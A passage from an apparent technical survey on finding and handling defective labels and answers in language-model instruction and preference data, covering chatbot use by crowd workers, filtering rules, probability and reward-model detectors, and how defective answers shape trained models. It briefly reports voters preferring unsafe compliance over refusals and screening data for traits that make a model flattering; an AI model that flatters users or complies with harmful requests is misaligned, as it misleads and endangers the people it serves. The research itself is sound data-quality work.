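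A larger sample can't correct for reviewers who overlook errors. TACRED's creators inspected 300 items from their dataset, which covers relations between people, organisations and other entities in text, and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later checked every item and found an error rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this as a reason to inspect more items, but random sampling error for 300 items is only about three percentage points. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as a stricter standard or more careful reading the second time.

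### Feedback and removal

Regular feedback can correct a misunderstanding before it spreads through the dataset. Lambert describes a typical order from a data vendor as six weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used for calibration. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones. To give useful feedback, buyers need training and evaluation software that can test each batch before the next one arrives. Feedback also changes the standard during the project, so the same answer may get different scores in week one and week five unless workers redo the early items.

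Lambert also writes that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what their contracts required until customers threatened legal or financial action. He names no firms, gives no figures and includes no replies from the companies, so his account is a warning to buyers but doesn't show how common the problem is.

When feedback doesn't help, a project can remove the worker. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed annotations from people it considered untrusted and people who consistently disagreed with others. Together with the other filters, this excluded about half of all annotations. OpenAssistant's moderators decided whose messages to inspect first by using a "Trollboard", which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Moderators could delete everything a person had contributed.

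A low agreement score is a good reason to inspect someone's work, but not to remove them automatically, because they may be a specialist who notices what others miss. Hidden test items and a conversation about a few disputed answers can help distinguish a specialist from a careless worker.

### Workers who use chatbots

Since late 2022, crowd workers have been able to paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) measured how common this was on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They paid $1 for each summary of a medical abstract and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text, using summaries that people had written for an earlier study and summaries from ChatGPT.

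The classifier attributed 21 of the summaries (46%) to a language model at a 50% probability threshold and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31–61% and 20–45%. Keystroke records supported the result. At the 98% threshold, the classifier marked none of the five summaries typed without pasting as machine-written, but it marked 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for other tasks.

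More recent results vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use if participants admitted it, or both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or pasted at least once per open question. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, so filtering by approval rate offered little protection. The Mechanical Turk figure may include people who clicked "yes" at random when asked about AI, and about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts.

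Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to useless responses from about 29% of the participants, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no chatbot use among 50 participants they had asked to avoid it. But they suspected only four cases in the group they hadn't asked, too few to show that asking works.

Speed is another unreliable signal. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds said they had seen machine-written responses, and 28 of those 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. In the drone survey, however, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users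 finish faster. Six of the 44 researchers kept suspected machine text in their data without special treatment.

None of these studies measured people who write instruction data or choose between answers. But writing an example answer is close to the summarising task, so a dataset labeled as human-written may contain chatbot text. Kilcher and colleagues banned OpenAssistant volunteers caught pasting from ChatGPT, and they also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". The search finds only careless copying, and they acknowledge that some machine text probably remains.

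Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings than in written answers because a click leaves no text to examine. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA banned language-model tools and asked raters to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, which gives reviewers some text to check. If several raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, their votes will tend to match. Kappa then rises, the Dawid-Skene model estimates high accuracy for these raters, and a rule that keeps the three closest votes may discard the vote of the only rater who read both answers.

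## How are defective examples found in a finished dataset?

A downloaded dataset usually contains only its records, without the test items and worker histories that help catch errors during collection. Having people recheck every record is expensive. Civil Comments, for example, contains about two million online comments that people labelled for seven kinds of offensive content. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that collecting ten judgements per label would cost about two million dollars, at 1.5 cents per judgement.

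Annotation error detection ranks or flags the records most likely to be wrong, so people can read those first. The simplest detectors are fixed rules. Others use a language model's probabilities, the outputs of other models, or the labels of similar records.

### Rules

Rules take little enough compute to run on every record, and they work well on defects with a recognisable form. Most rules also flag some good records, so it helps to read a sample of the records each rule flags before deleting any.

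| Check | What it flags | Good records it may also flag | Defects it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty fields | Blank answers, "N/A", `<No Output>` | A form in which "N/A" is correct | Answers that only claim to have done the task |
| Duplicates | Records that match once case and spacing are ignored | Repeated prompts with different good answers, if the check compares only prompts | Paraphrases |
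| Identical chosen and rejected responses | Pairs without a difference to learn from | Almost none | Pairs that differ in one irrelevant word |
| Speaker and field markers | "Human:", "### Response:" or "18. Instruction:" inside a field | Film scripts, interviews | Misspelled markers, such as "User;" |
| Truncated endings | Answers without final punctuation, unclosed code blocks | Poems, lists, one-word answers | Cuts at the end of a sentence |
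| Wrong language | Answers in a different language from the prompt | Translations, language lessons | Very short or mixed-language answers |

A preference pair with two identical responses wastes computing time but has no effect on training, because the responses' scores are always equal and the preference loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model's parameters are. Two copies of a pair with opposite labels are more informative, because they indicate either a disagreement or a swapped label. A duplicate check finds them only if it ignores which response is marked as chosen.

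### The TOUMAII funnel

*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) reports how many pairs each filtering rule removed from a very large preference dataset for training models to call tools, for example by sending a city name to a weather service. Machines produced both calls in every pair. The chosen call comes from Toucan, an existing collection of synthetic conversations, and one of six small language models generated the rejected call from the same conversation history.

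| Step | Pairs | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pairs | 9,648,704 | 100% |
| Removed: both calls score the same | 2,795,897 | 29.0% |
| Removed: chosen call contains free text of over 30 words | 1,652,192 | 17.1% |
| Removed: rejected call matches a later chosen call | 81,318 | 0.8% |
| Removed: multi-turn record also appears among the single-turn records | 661,861 | 6.9% |
| Remaining | 4,515,503 | 46.8% |

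Some pairs broke more than one of the first three rules, so the removals add up to slightly more than the actual loss.

Only 46.8% of the candidate pairs survived, but the removed pairs didn't all contain mistakes. In the largest group of removed pairs, the small model had made the same call as the reference, so there was no worse answer to learn from. The rule about long text removes pairs that the software can't judge, since two differently worded emails may be equally good. It also leaves the dataset with few examples of calls that contain long text. When Pötzsch and colleagues applied the same process to another source, ToolACE, 77.1% of the pairs survived, and only 264 of the 130,782 candidates broke the rule about long text.

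These rules measure agreement with the reference call, which isn't always the same as correctness. In one pair, the chosen call requests the price of Bitcoin in "usd" and the rejected one in "USD". A case-sensitive service would refuse the second call, but others might accept both. The reference can also be wrong. Pötzsch and colleagues selected successful conversations rather than checking every call, and they acknowledge that a chosen call may therefore fail and be corrected later in the conversation.

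### DONKII's four scores

A rule finds only the patterns its author anticipated. For DONKII, Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested scores that don't require a list of known defects. They trained a model on the dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each token of each answer. Faulty answers should tend to get lower probabilities than good ones.

Training passes through the dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. Let $p_{e,l}$ be the probability of answer token $l$ in epoch $e$, with $E$ epochs and $L$ tokens. The four scores are perplexity, average probability, minimum probability and area under the margin (AUM):

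$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_{e,l}\right)$$

$$P_\mu = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e,l} p_{e,l}, \qquad P_{\min} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\min_{l}\, p_{e,l}$$

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e,l}\left(\max_{v \neq y_l} p_e(v) - p_{e,l}\right)$$

In the last formula, $p_e(v)$ is the probability of another token $v$ at the same position, so AUM measures how much more likely the model's top alternative is than the recorded token. The minus signs in the second and third formulas make a higher score always mean a more suspicious record.

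Take an answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 in a single epoch:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6)^(−1/4) | 2.19 |
| Average probability | −(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6) / 4 | −0.60 |
| Minimum probability | −0.1 | −0.10 |

AUM also requires the probability of the best alternative to each token. If these are 0.05, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is −0.34.

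The scores can rank the same records differently. If the third token belongs to a rare surname and has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, perplexity rises to 6.94, while the average probability score barely changes, from −0.60 to −0.58. An answer whose four tokens all have a probability of 0.3 has a perplexity of only 3.33 but an average probability score of −0.30. The answer with the surname is therefore more suspicious by perplexity but less suspicious by average probability. Correct answers often contain a rare name or number, which may help explain why average probability did better in the tests.

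### How well the scores found errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured each ranking by its average precision. They went down the list from the most suspicious record, calculated what share of the records so far were faulty each time they reached a faulty one, and averaged these shares. For example, if the faulty records in a list of four are first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 83%. A random order gives roughly the share of faulty records in the whole set.

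| Dataset | Errors | Random order | Best result with average probability | Best result with any other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Planted | 50.0% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Natural | 34.9% | 48.1% | 34.5% |
| Alpaca | Natural | 45.1% | 55.4% | 54.5% |

Average probability was the best score on all three datasets, but it beat a random order by much less on natural errors than on planted ones. Planted errors can be unusually easy to find. In five P3 tasks, the researchers replaced every answer with an empty one, which a simple rule would catch. In other tasks, they replaced half the answers with text from a small language model or with answers to other records, or cut half the prompts to half their length.

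The best results also depend on choosing the right model size. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried four sizes of T5, an older family of language models. The smallest worked best on P3 and Alpaca. The second-largest worked best on Super-Natural Instructions, where the smallest did worse than a random order whichever of the four scores was used. Someone with a new dataset has no known errors to guide this choice. With the second-smallest model, which the researchers recommend as a starting point, average probability scored 81.7% on P3, 42.4% on Super-Natural Instructions and 51.9% on Alpaca.

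Results varied by type of error too. Among the Alpaca records, average probability did much better than chance on factual and mathematical errors (55.7% against 29.8%) and on requests that lacked necessary information (72.2% against 48.0%), though these groups were small, with 14 and 13 errors. On noise, which includes stray technical text, average probability scored 49.8% against 48.4% for chance. A prompt with a stray "No input" can still have an ordinary answer, so the probabilities of the answer's tokens may be little help in detecting the defect, but a text search would find it.

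These percentages don't carry over to a dataset with fewer errors. Suppose a detector flags 60% of faulty records and 20% of good ones. If half of the records are faulty, 75% of the flags are correct. If only 3% are faulty, about 8% are correct, and people must read roughly 12 flagged records to find one error.

### Scoring whole tasks

For Super-Natural Instructions, Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked whole tasks by the combined scores of their records, which raised average precision from 48.1% to 69.3%. This helped because an error in a task's template can affect most of its answers. Unrelated things, such as rare words, also affect an individual answer's score, but their effects largely cancel out over many records.

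For example, if a template error raises each record's score by half a standard deviation, the shift is hard to see in one record. But the average of 64 independent scores varies only one-eighth as much, so the same shift is four standard deviations of the average. The median worked better than the mean in the experiment, perhaps because a few extreme scores affect it less. Perplexity was the best score for tasks, but average probability was better for individual records.

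Part of the increase may come from a higher chance baseline. If the ranking compared the 17 faulty tasks with their 17 corrected versions, a random order would score about 50%, up from 34.9% for individual records. The lead over chance would then have grown from 13 points to 19. The method doesn't apply directly to Alpaca, which has no groups of this kind. It could work for other datasets if the builder recorded which worker, script or generation call produced each example, since these can also cause repeated errors.

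### Instruction-following difficulty

An answer can be unlikely because it is faulty or simply because it contains unusual words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, separate the two by checking how much the prompt helps the model predict the answer. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the model's average loss on the answer with the prompt, divided by its loss on the same answer without the prompt. Later work, including Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), uses perplexities instead:

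$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{ppl}(y \mid x)}{\text{ppl}(y)}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the two versions give different values, but both equal 1 when the prompt makes no difference.

Suppose the four-token answer from before has a perplexity of 2.19 with its prompt. Without the prompt, its tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.5, for a perplexity of 4.47. The ratio of the first perplexity to the second is 0.49, so the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict. Suppose a script then attaches the same answer to an unrelated prompt, which gives the first token a probability of 0.15 and leaves the others the same as without a prompt. The perplexity with the prompt is now 4.81 and the ratio is 1.07. A ratio near or above 1 suggests an off-topic response, because the prompt doesn't make the answer any easier to predict.

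But good answers can also have high ratios. A request to write a story leaves the names, plot and wording open, so it does little to help the model predict individual tokens. "Write story" and "generate story" were the most common kinds of request among the 5% of Alpaca records with the highest ratios. "Rewrite sentence" and "edit sentence" were the most common among the lowest 5%, because their answers repeat much of the prompt. Li and colleagues discard records with ratios above 1, which they suspect are faulty, but prefer high ratios below 1 because they consider creative and complex requests useful for training.

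A low ratio doesn't guarantee a good answer either. The question "How do I make a piñata?" makes an explanation of what a piñata is much easier to predict, even though that explanation doesn't answer it. An answer that merely copies the instruction also gets a low ratio.

Filtering by Li and colleagues' ratio can also miss concatenated responses. Suppose an answer has 40 relevant tokens with an average loss of 1 with the prompt and 2 without it, followed by 10 unrelated tokens with an average loss of 2 either way. The ratio is 0.5 for the relevant part and 0.6 for the whole answer, far below the threshold of 1. Scoring the answer in short segments would make the unrelated part easier to detect.

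Yeh and Li also use the ratio to clean preference pairs. They subtract the rejected response's ratio from the chosen response's and flag the pairs with the lowest difference, which treats a high ratio as a sign of quality. If an on-topic chosen response has a ratio of 0.5 and an off-topic rejected one has 1.1, the difference is −0.6. The rule will tend to flag this pair, even though its label is correct.

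### LLM judges

A more direct way to check a preference label is to ask a language model which answer is better. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both answers in each pair and counted a label as incorrect if the rejected answer scored higher. They randomized the order of the answers because model judges may favor an answer for its position.

Like human comparisons, this method doesn't handle two bad answers well. Yeh and Li read 100 HH pairs (machine-written answers labeled by crowd workers) on which the judge and a committee of reward models disagreed. The two answers were usually similar in quality. When both were harmful, the judge agreed with the original label about half the time, so it kept about half of these pairs as apparently reliable. A better check for this defect would be to ask the judge whether either answer is acceptable before asking which is better.

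A judge can also repeat the original rater's mistakes. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so agreement with a related model is weaker evidence that those ratings are correct than agreement with an independent expert.

### The reward gap

A reward model trained on the dataset can also help find labels that are inconsistent with the rest. The reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. If most labels are right, the model learns the general pattern behind them and gives a negative gap to many of the pairs that contradict it. A single model may give an unusual gap by chance, so Yeh and Li averaged the gaps from eight models trained with different random seeds. They then treated the 10, 20, 30 or 40% of pairs with the lowest average gaps as mislabelled.

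Since the developer sets this percentage in advance, the method flags the same number of pairs in a clean dataset as in a noisy one of the same size. If 5% of labels are wrong and the developer flags 30% of the pairs, at least five out of six flagged pairs are labeled correctly. Many of these will have small gaps because their two answers are nearly equal.

Like Cleanlab's software, the reward model can miss mistakes that raters make consistently, and it may even flag the labels of the few raters who chose the correct answer. It can also miss individual errors if it memorises them during training. Scoring each pair with models that did not train on it reduces that risk, but doesn't help with consistent mistakes.

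### Committees of reward models

Reward models trained elsewhere are less likely to share a dataset's particular errors. Yeh and Li scored each pair with six public reward models and counted a vote against the label whenever a model scored the rejected response higher. They tested two rules, one that flagged pairs with at least four votes against the label and one that required all six.

Suppose each model judges 80% of clear pairs correctly, and the models make their mistakes independently:

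| Pair | Flagged by at least four | Flagged by all six |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 90% | 26% |
| Correct label | 1.7% | 0.006% |
| Answers equally good or bad | 34% | 1.6% |

The majority rule finds most wrong labels with few false alarms, while the unanimous rule misses about three-quarters of the wrong labels. However, real reward models are not independent. Many were trained on similar preference data, so they may all give higher scores to long or confident answers. If they do, their combined vote provides less evidence than it does in the table.

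Yeh and Li argue that a committee handles two equally bad answers better than a single judge does, because such pairs get mixed votes, which makes them more likely to be removed. But their majority rule keeps a pair when the vote is 3–3. If no model has a real reason to prefer either answer, the rule flags about 34% of these pairs, compared with 50% for a single judge. Removing pairs with mixed votes would catch more of them, but it would also remove reasonable disagreements.

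The committee's flags can also reveal problems other than wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs and 50 unflagged ones from HelpSteer2, a dataset of mostly model-written answers scored by humans. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. These prompts tend to get generic or invented answers, so neither ranking of the two answers may be worth learning.

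Nobody has a complete list of the wrong labels in preference data to test these detectors against, so Yeh and Li compared the detectors by the quality of the models trained after cleaning. That comparison can't measure how many errors a detector missed or how many correct labels it flagged.

### Comparing each label with its neighbors

Zhu and colleagues look for labels that differ from those of similar texts. Their software converts each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares each text's label with those of its nearest neighbors and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. If seven of a conversation's ten neighbors are labeled harmful and three harmless, the label "harmful" scores 0.92 and "harmless" scores 0.39, so the software would flag a "harmless" label as suspect.

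The software estimates the error rate from disagreements between neighbors to decide how many labels to flag. It assumes that close neighbors have the same true label. If each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, two neighbors have different labels with probability $2e(1-e)$. A disagreement rate of 18% then implies that 10% of labels are wrong. The full method also compares groups of three, which lets it estimate separate error rates for harmful and harmless texts.

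Mislabeling rates determine how many labels the software flags. Suppose half of the texts are harmful, 20% of the harmful texts are labelled "harmless", and 10% of the harmless texts are labelled "harmful". Among all texts labelled "harmless", 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, are actually harmful. The software therefore flags the 18% of these labels that agree least with their neighbors.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 11 sets of labels about harmful content and flagged an average of 6.16% of the labels, with rates ranging from about 2% to 15%. The rate was 15.1% for individual conversations from the harmlessness part of HH. They had split each pair of conversations and labelled one harmless and the other harmful, which introduced new errors because both may be harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4%.

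Splitting also produced errors in Anthropic's red-team data, conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. Zhu and colleagues cut the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so the reply "What exactly do you need help with?" was labelled harmful. The software sensibly changed this label, but the researchers had introduced it themselves.

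The method works best when similar texts need the same label, which is doubtful for preference pairs. Two pairs about burglary may have very similar embeddings even if the first answer is better in one pair and the second is better in the other. The two conversations in an HH pair often differ only in the last reply, which makes the difference harder to detect in an embedding of the whole pair. The method also misses groups of similar texts that share the same wrong label, because their labels agree with one another.

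### Describing patterns in the labels

The detectors so far produce a score or a flag, and people still have to work out what went wrong. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead produce written descriptions of what raters in a dataset tend to prefer. Their method has three steps:

1. It subtracts the embedding of one answer from that of the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers into a few separate features, then represents the difference. The autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
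2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the method drops descriptions that don't match the feature.
3. A statistical model estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, while holding length constant.

The third step uses the logistic model

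$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ shows whether raters tended to choose or reject answers with the feature.

On the public voting site LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH, by contrast, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that people usually preferred unsafe content to a proper refusal. Sorting the dataset by this feature allows these pairs to be inspected or relabeled first.

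The labels may accurately record the voters' preferences and still be wrong for a developer who wants a safe assistant.

The descriptions can also mislead. In Community Alignment, which records people's choices between model answers designed to express different values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to many of the questions, rather than because people were hostile to environmental concerns. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

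Across the datasets, the features predicted choices less well than a trained reward model. On a measure equivalent to how often a predictor ranks a chosen answer above a rejected one, the features averaged 67% and the reward model 77%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When checked against the reasons that Community Alignment's annotators wrote, at least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features capture some real reasons but leave many choices unexplained.

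They are also poorly suited to finding false answers. Movva and colleagues left out most mathematics and coding questions because text embeddings probably don't represent whether an answer is correct. Because the method looks for patterns across many pairs, it also can't identify an isolated misclick.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) has a similar aim but uses a language model to summarise preference data as a list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the votes against refusals, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

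### Features inside the model

A language model's internal activations may contain more information about correctness than embeddings, which come from a separate program. *SparseRM* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to Google's Gemma 2 model and selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four of the ten strongest features concern whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Internal features are therefore a promising way to find false answers, although separating answers in a benchmark is easier than finding a few mistakes in a large, mixed dataset.

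*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does something similar for reward models. GPT-4o describes the texts that activate each feature, and the method sorts features by whether they tend to appear with preferred or rejected answers. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and responsible communication. These descriptions could help someone inspecting a pair with a negative reward gap see whether the model reacted to an answer's substance or its style.

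Persona vectors use internal activations to screen instruction data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can derive such a vector from a plain description of a character trait. It compares the model's average activations when it expresses the trait with those when it doesn't:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

To screen a training example, the software measures how far its activations $h$ differ from the base model's activations $h_0$ in the direction of the trait:

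$$\text{projection difference} = \frac{(h - h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

For example, if $v$ represents flattery, a large positive value means that training on the example is likely to make the model more flattering. According to the textbook, this can catch examples that an LLM-based content filter misses. This is plausible, since an example can encourage a trait without containing prohibited content. But the developer has to specify each trait in advance, and an answer that gives an incorrect square root in an appropriate tone may not stand out on any of them.

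## What do defective responses do to a model that imitates them?

A model trained on defective answers readily learns a defect that many of them share, such as a stray speaker label at the end, and is less affected by mistakes that have nothing in common. Both effects follow from the SFT loss, which rewards the model for predicting every recorded token, good or bad.

### Shared and scattered defects

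Suppose that a share $f$ of the answers in a dataset end with a leaked "Human:" and the rest end with the closing marker. If nothing else in the text separates the two groups, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to "Human:" at that point, the average loss there is

$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=f$. With 2% of answers affected, a fully trained model that samples from its probabilities would write "Human:" after about one answer in 50. Since the label can follow any answer, the model also writes it on prompts that aren't in the dataset. A model that always picks the most likely token would not write the label, so a model can have a defect that doesn't show up in every test.

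Suppose instead that 2% of the answers contain unrelated factual errors. Learning that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil has little effect on how the model answers a question about birth years. The errors also push the model's parameters in unrelated directions. A hundred such pushes of equal size add up to only about 10 times a single push, compared with 100 times if they were all in the same direction.

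A model can still learn to reproduce a rare defect consistently if the defect always follows the same kind of prompt, because $f$ is then close to 1 for that prompt. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found an example in T0, a model trained on P3. One P3 template is for judging whether two questions have the same meaning, and an error had left all the recorded answers for that template empty. T0 always responds to that template with an empty string.

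The same researchers also ran a preliminary test of how errors affect a model in general. They trained a three-billion-parameter T5 model on 6,985 records from 117 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, about 8% of which were faulty, and a second model on the same records with the faulty ones corrected. On new tasks, the first model scored 35.7% and the second 35.9% on RougeL, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The model trained on the errors also produced correct answers to requests whose recorded answers had been wrong.

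However, all the faulty records came from 17 tasks, and the test excluded every task in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that the errors hardly spread to other tasks, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs those 17.

Even correct answers can teach a model bad habits. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn accidental links between the form of a prompt and the kind of answer that follows. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, is public, so Murray and colleagues were able to trace many such failures to patterns in its SFT examples. Checking each record separately for errors would miss these patterns.

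### When to stop

A concatenated response contains another request or answer before the closing marker. A model trained on such responses learns to continue where it should stop, and to write the next request itself.

Pretrained models may already keep writing after they have answered a question. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of US bar exam questions, a baseline Llama 2 model answered the question and then made up new ones, with answer options, until it reached the token limit. Fine-tuning reduced the problem. Training on concatenated answers therefore works against one of the basic things SFT teaches, which is to stop when the answer is complete.

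The effect of a truncated answer depends on when it was cut. If the training software cuts the answer, it removes the closing marker. But if the answer was already incomplete when the builder saved it, the chat template adds a closing marker after the fragment, which teaches the model to stop mid-sentence.

The closest test of a missing stop signal is in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026). Their software had left the end token out of the loss during continued pretraining, a further round of next-word prediction before SFT. Most benchmark scores improved, but the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half, to 25.14. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing. When Li and colleagues restored the end token to the loss without changing the data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra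 training. This case was extreme because the loss excluded the end token in every example, whereas truncation usually affects only some.

Training on too many end tokens makes a model stop too early. *BackPlay (2026)* describes this problem in a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The software padded short answers with end tokens and trained the model to predict all of them.

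Training on short answers, even correct ones, can make a model stop too soon. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models mainly on classification and other tasks with short answers, then tested them on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. With a limit of 768 tokens, an untuned four-billion-parameter model solved 78.0% of the problems, but the tuned version solved only 19.5%. The tuned models finished well within 192 tokens, while the untuned ones needed more to work through the problems. Scores also fell when the researchers selected training data by its correct labels, so wrong answers can't be the main cause.

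With a limit of 192 tokens, the untuned model also scored 19.5% because the limit cut off its reasoning, so that test did not show the damage from fine-tuning. For a nine-billion-parameter model, the short limit made a loss of about 10 points look like a gain of 13.

No known experiment has added concatenated responses or leaked template text to a measured share of a clean dataset and then counted how often the tuned model reproduces them. There is good reason to expect that it would, because the training loss rewards imitation, but it is not known how common these defects must be in the data before they become noticeable in the output. The experiment would have to sample many answers and check their endings, since a grader that reads only the first line would miss both defects.

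### Whether to use the prompt

Off-topic responses weaken the link between prompt and answer. Suppose that a script replaces a share $f$ of the answers with random answers from the same dataset. The distribution that fits these data best is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=(1-f)\,q(y\mid x)+f\,q(y)$$

where $q(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of proper answers to prompt $x$ and $q(y)$ is the distribution of all answers in the dataset. At $f=1$, the prompt makes no difference. But if three-quarters of the answers are random draws from 10,000, each unrelated answer has a probability of only 0.0075%, while the proper answers together still have 25%. A model that favors likely text may therefore keep answering the question until almost all the data are off-topic.

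Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) observed something close to this in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*. They combined filtered records from Alpaca (machine-written) and Dolly (human-written) into a set of 11,265, then corrupted 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers in one of four ways. They trained 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. A language model judged whether the outputs followed the corrupted pattern and whether they were accurate.

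| Corruption | Outputs that follow the pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in reverse order | Nearly all, from 25% corruption | Near 0% from 25% corruption |
| Words in reverse order | Nearly all, from 25% corruption | About 45% at 25% corruption, then lower |
| Answer that contradicts the request | Levels off at about 70% | About 25% even at high corruption |
| Random answer from another record | Rises slowly, nearly all only at 100% | Falls gradually from 80% to 0% |

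Random answers share no content, so a model can imitate them only by ignoring the prompt. An answer that contradicts the request still depends on it, and many models learned to give such answers when 25% of their training data was corrupted. Larger models generally learned this better, which Scaria and colleagues call a "capability curse".

Reversed text is the most regular of the four defects, and models learned it fastest. They also reversed their answers more often than the loss predicts, since a model that matched its data at 25% corruption would reverse only a quarter of them. Scaria and colleagues suspect a weakness in how models handle tokens, but that doesn't explain why the models reversed nearly all their answers. The accuracy figures for reversed text need care because the software reversed each output back before grading, which would have garbled any answer that the model wrote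 normally.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about real datasets. The lowest level of corruption was 25%, far more than the few percent of answers that Argilla's annotators corrected in Dolly. The baseline was also the original instruction-tuned models rather than copies trained on the clean answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused part of each drop.

Corrupted answers don't necessarily erase what a model can do. *Corrupted but Not Broken (2025)* examines a model that takes both images and text, trained on 100,000 examples, 60% of them corrupted. Its average score was 39.1. Disabling less than 1.4% of its parameters, chosen because they strongly affected corrupted answers but not clean ones, raised the score to 57.1. A model trained only on 40,000 clean examples, as many as the corrupted set contained, scored 59.3. Most of the drop in score therefore came from learned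 behavior that could be removed rather than from missing knowledge.

### Gains that survive wrong answers

Some of the benefit of instruction data doesn't depend on correct answers. In 2023, Po-Nien Kung and Nanyun Peng trained models on instructions whose worked examples had wrong outputs, and the models did about as well as those given correct examples. On classification tasks with little training data, instruction tuning raised accuracy from 30% to 43%, but guessing at random among the permitted answers reached 42.6%, so most of the gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed, such as "yes" and "no".

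Gan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They wrote the same content in four answer formats and compared the direction in which each dataset would move a model's parameters. They measured how closely the part of that direction that varies with format matched that of clean data for the same task. The similarity was 0.978 for other clean data, 0.971 for data with shuffled labels, 0.973 for data with mismatched content, and 0.365 for data in which only the format was changed. A model therefore learns nearly the same thing about format from wrong answers in the right format as from correct ones.

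This applies mainly to tasks with a short list of possible answers. A request for medical advice has no such list, and a model that imitates the form of a good answer can still give unsafe advice.

### Small curated sets

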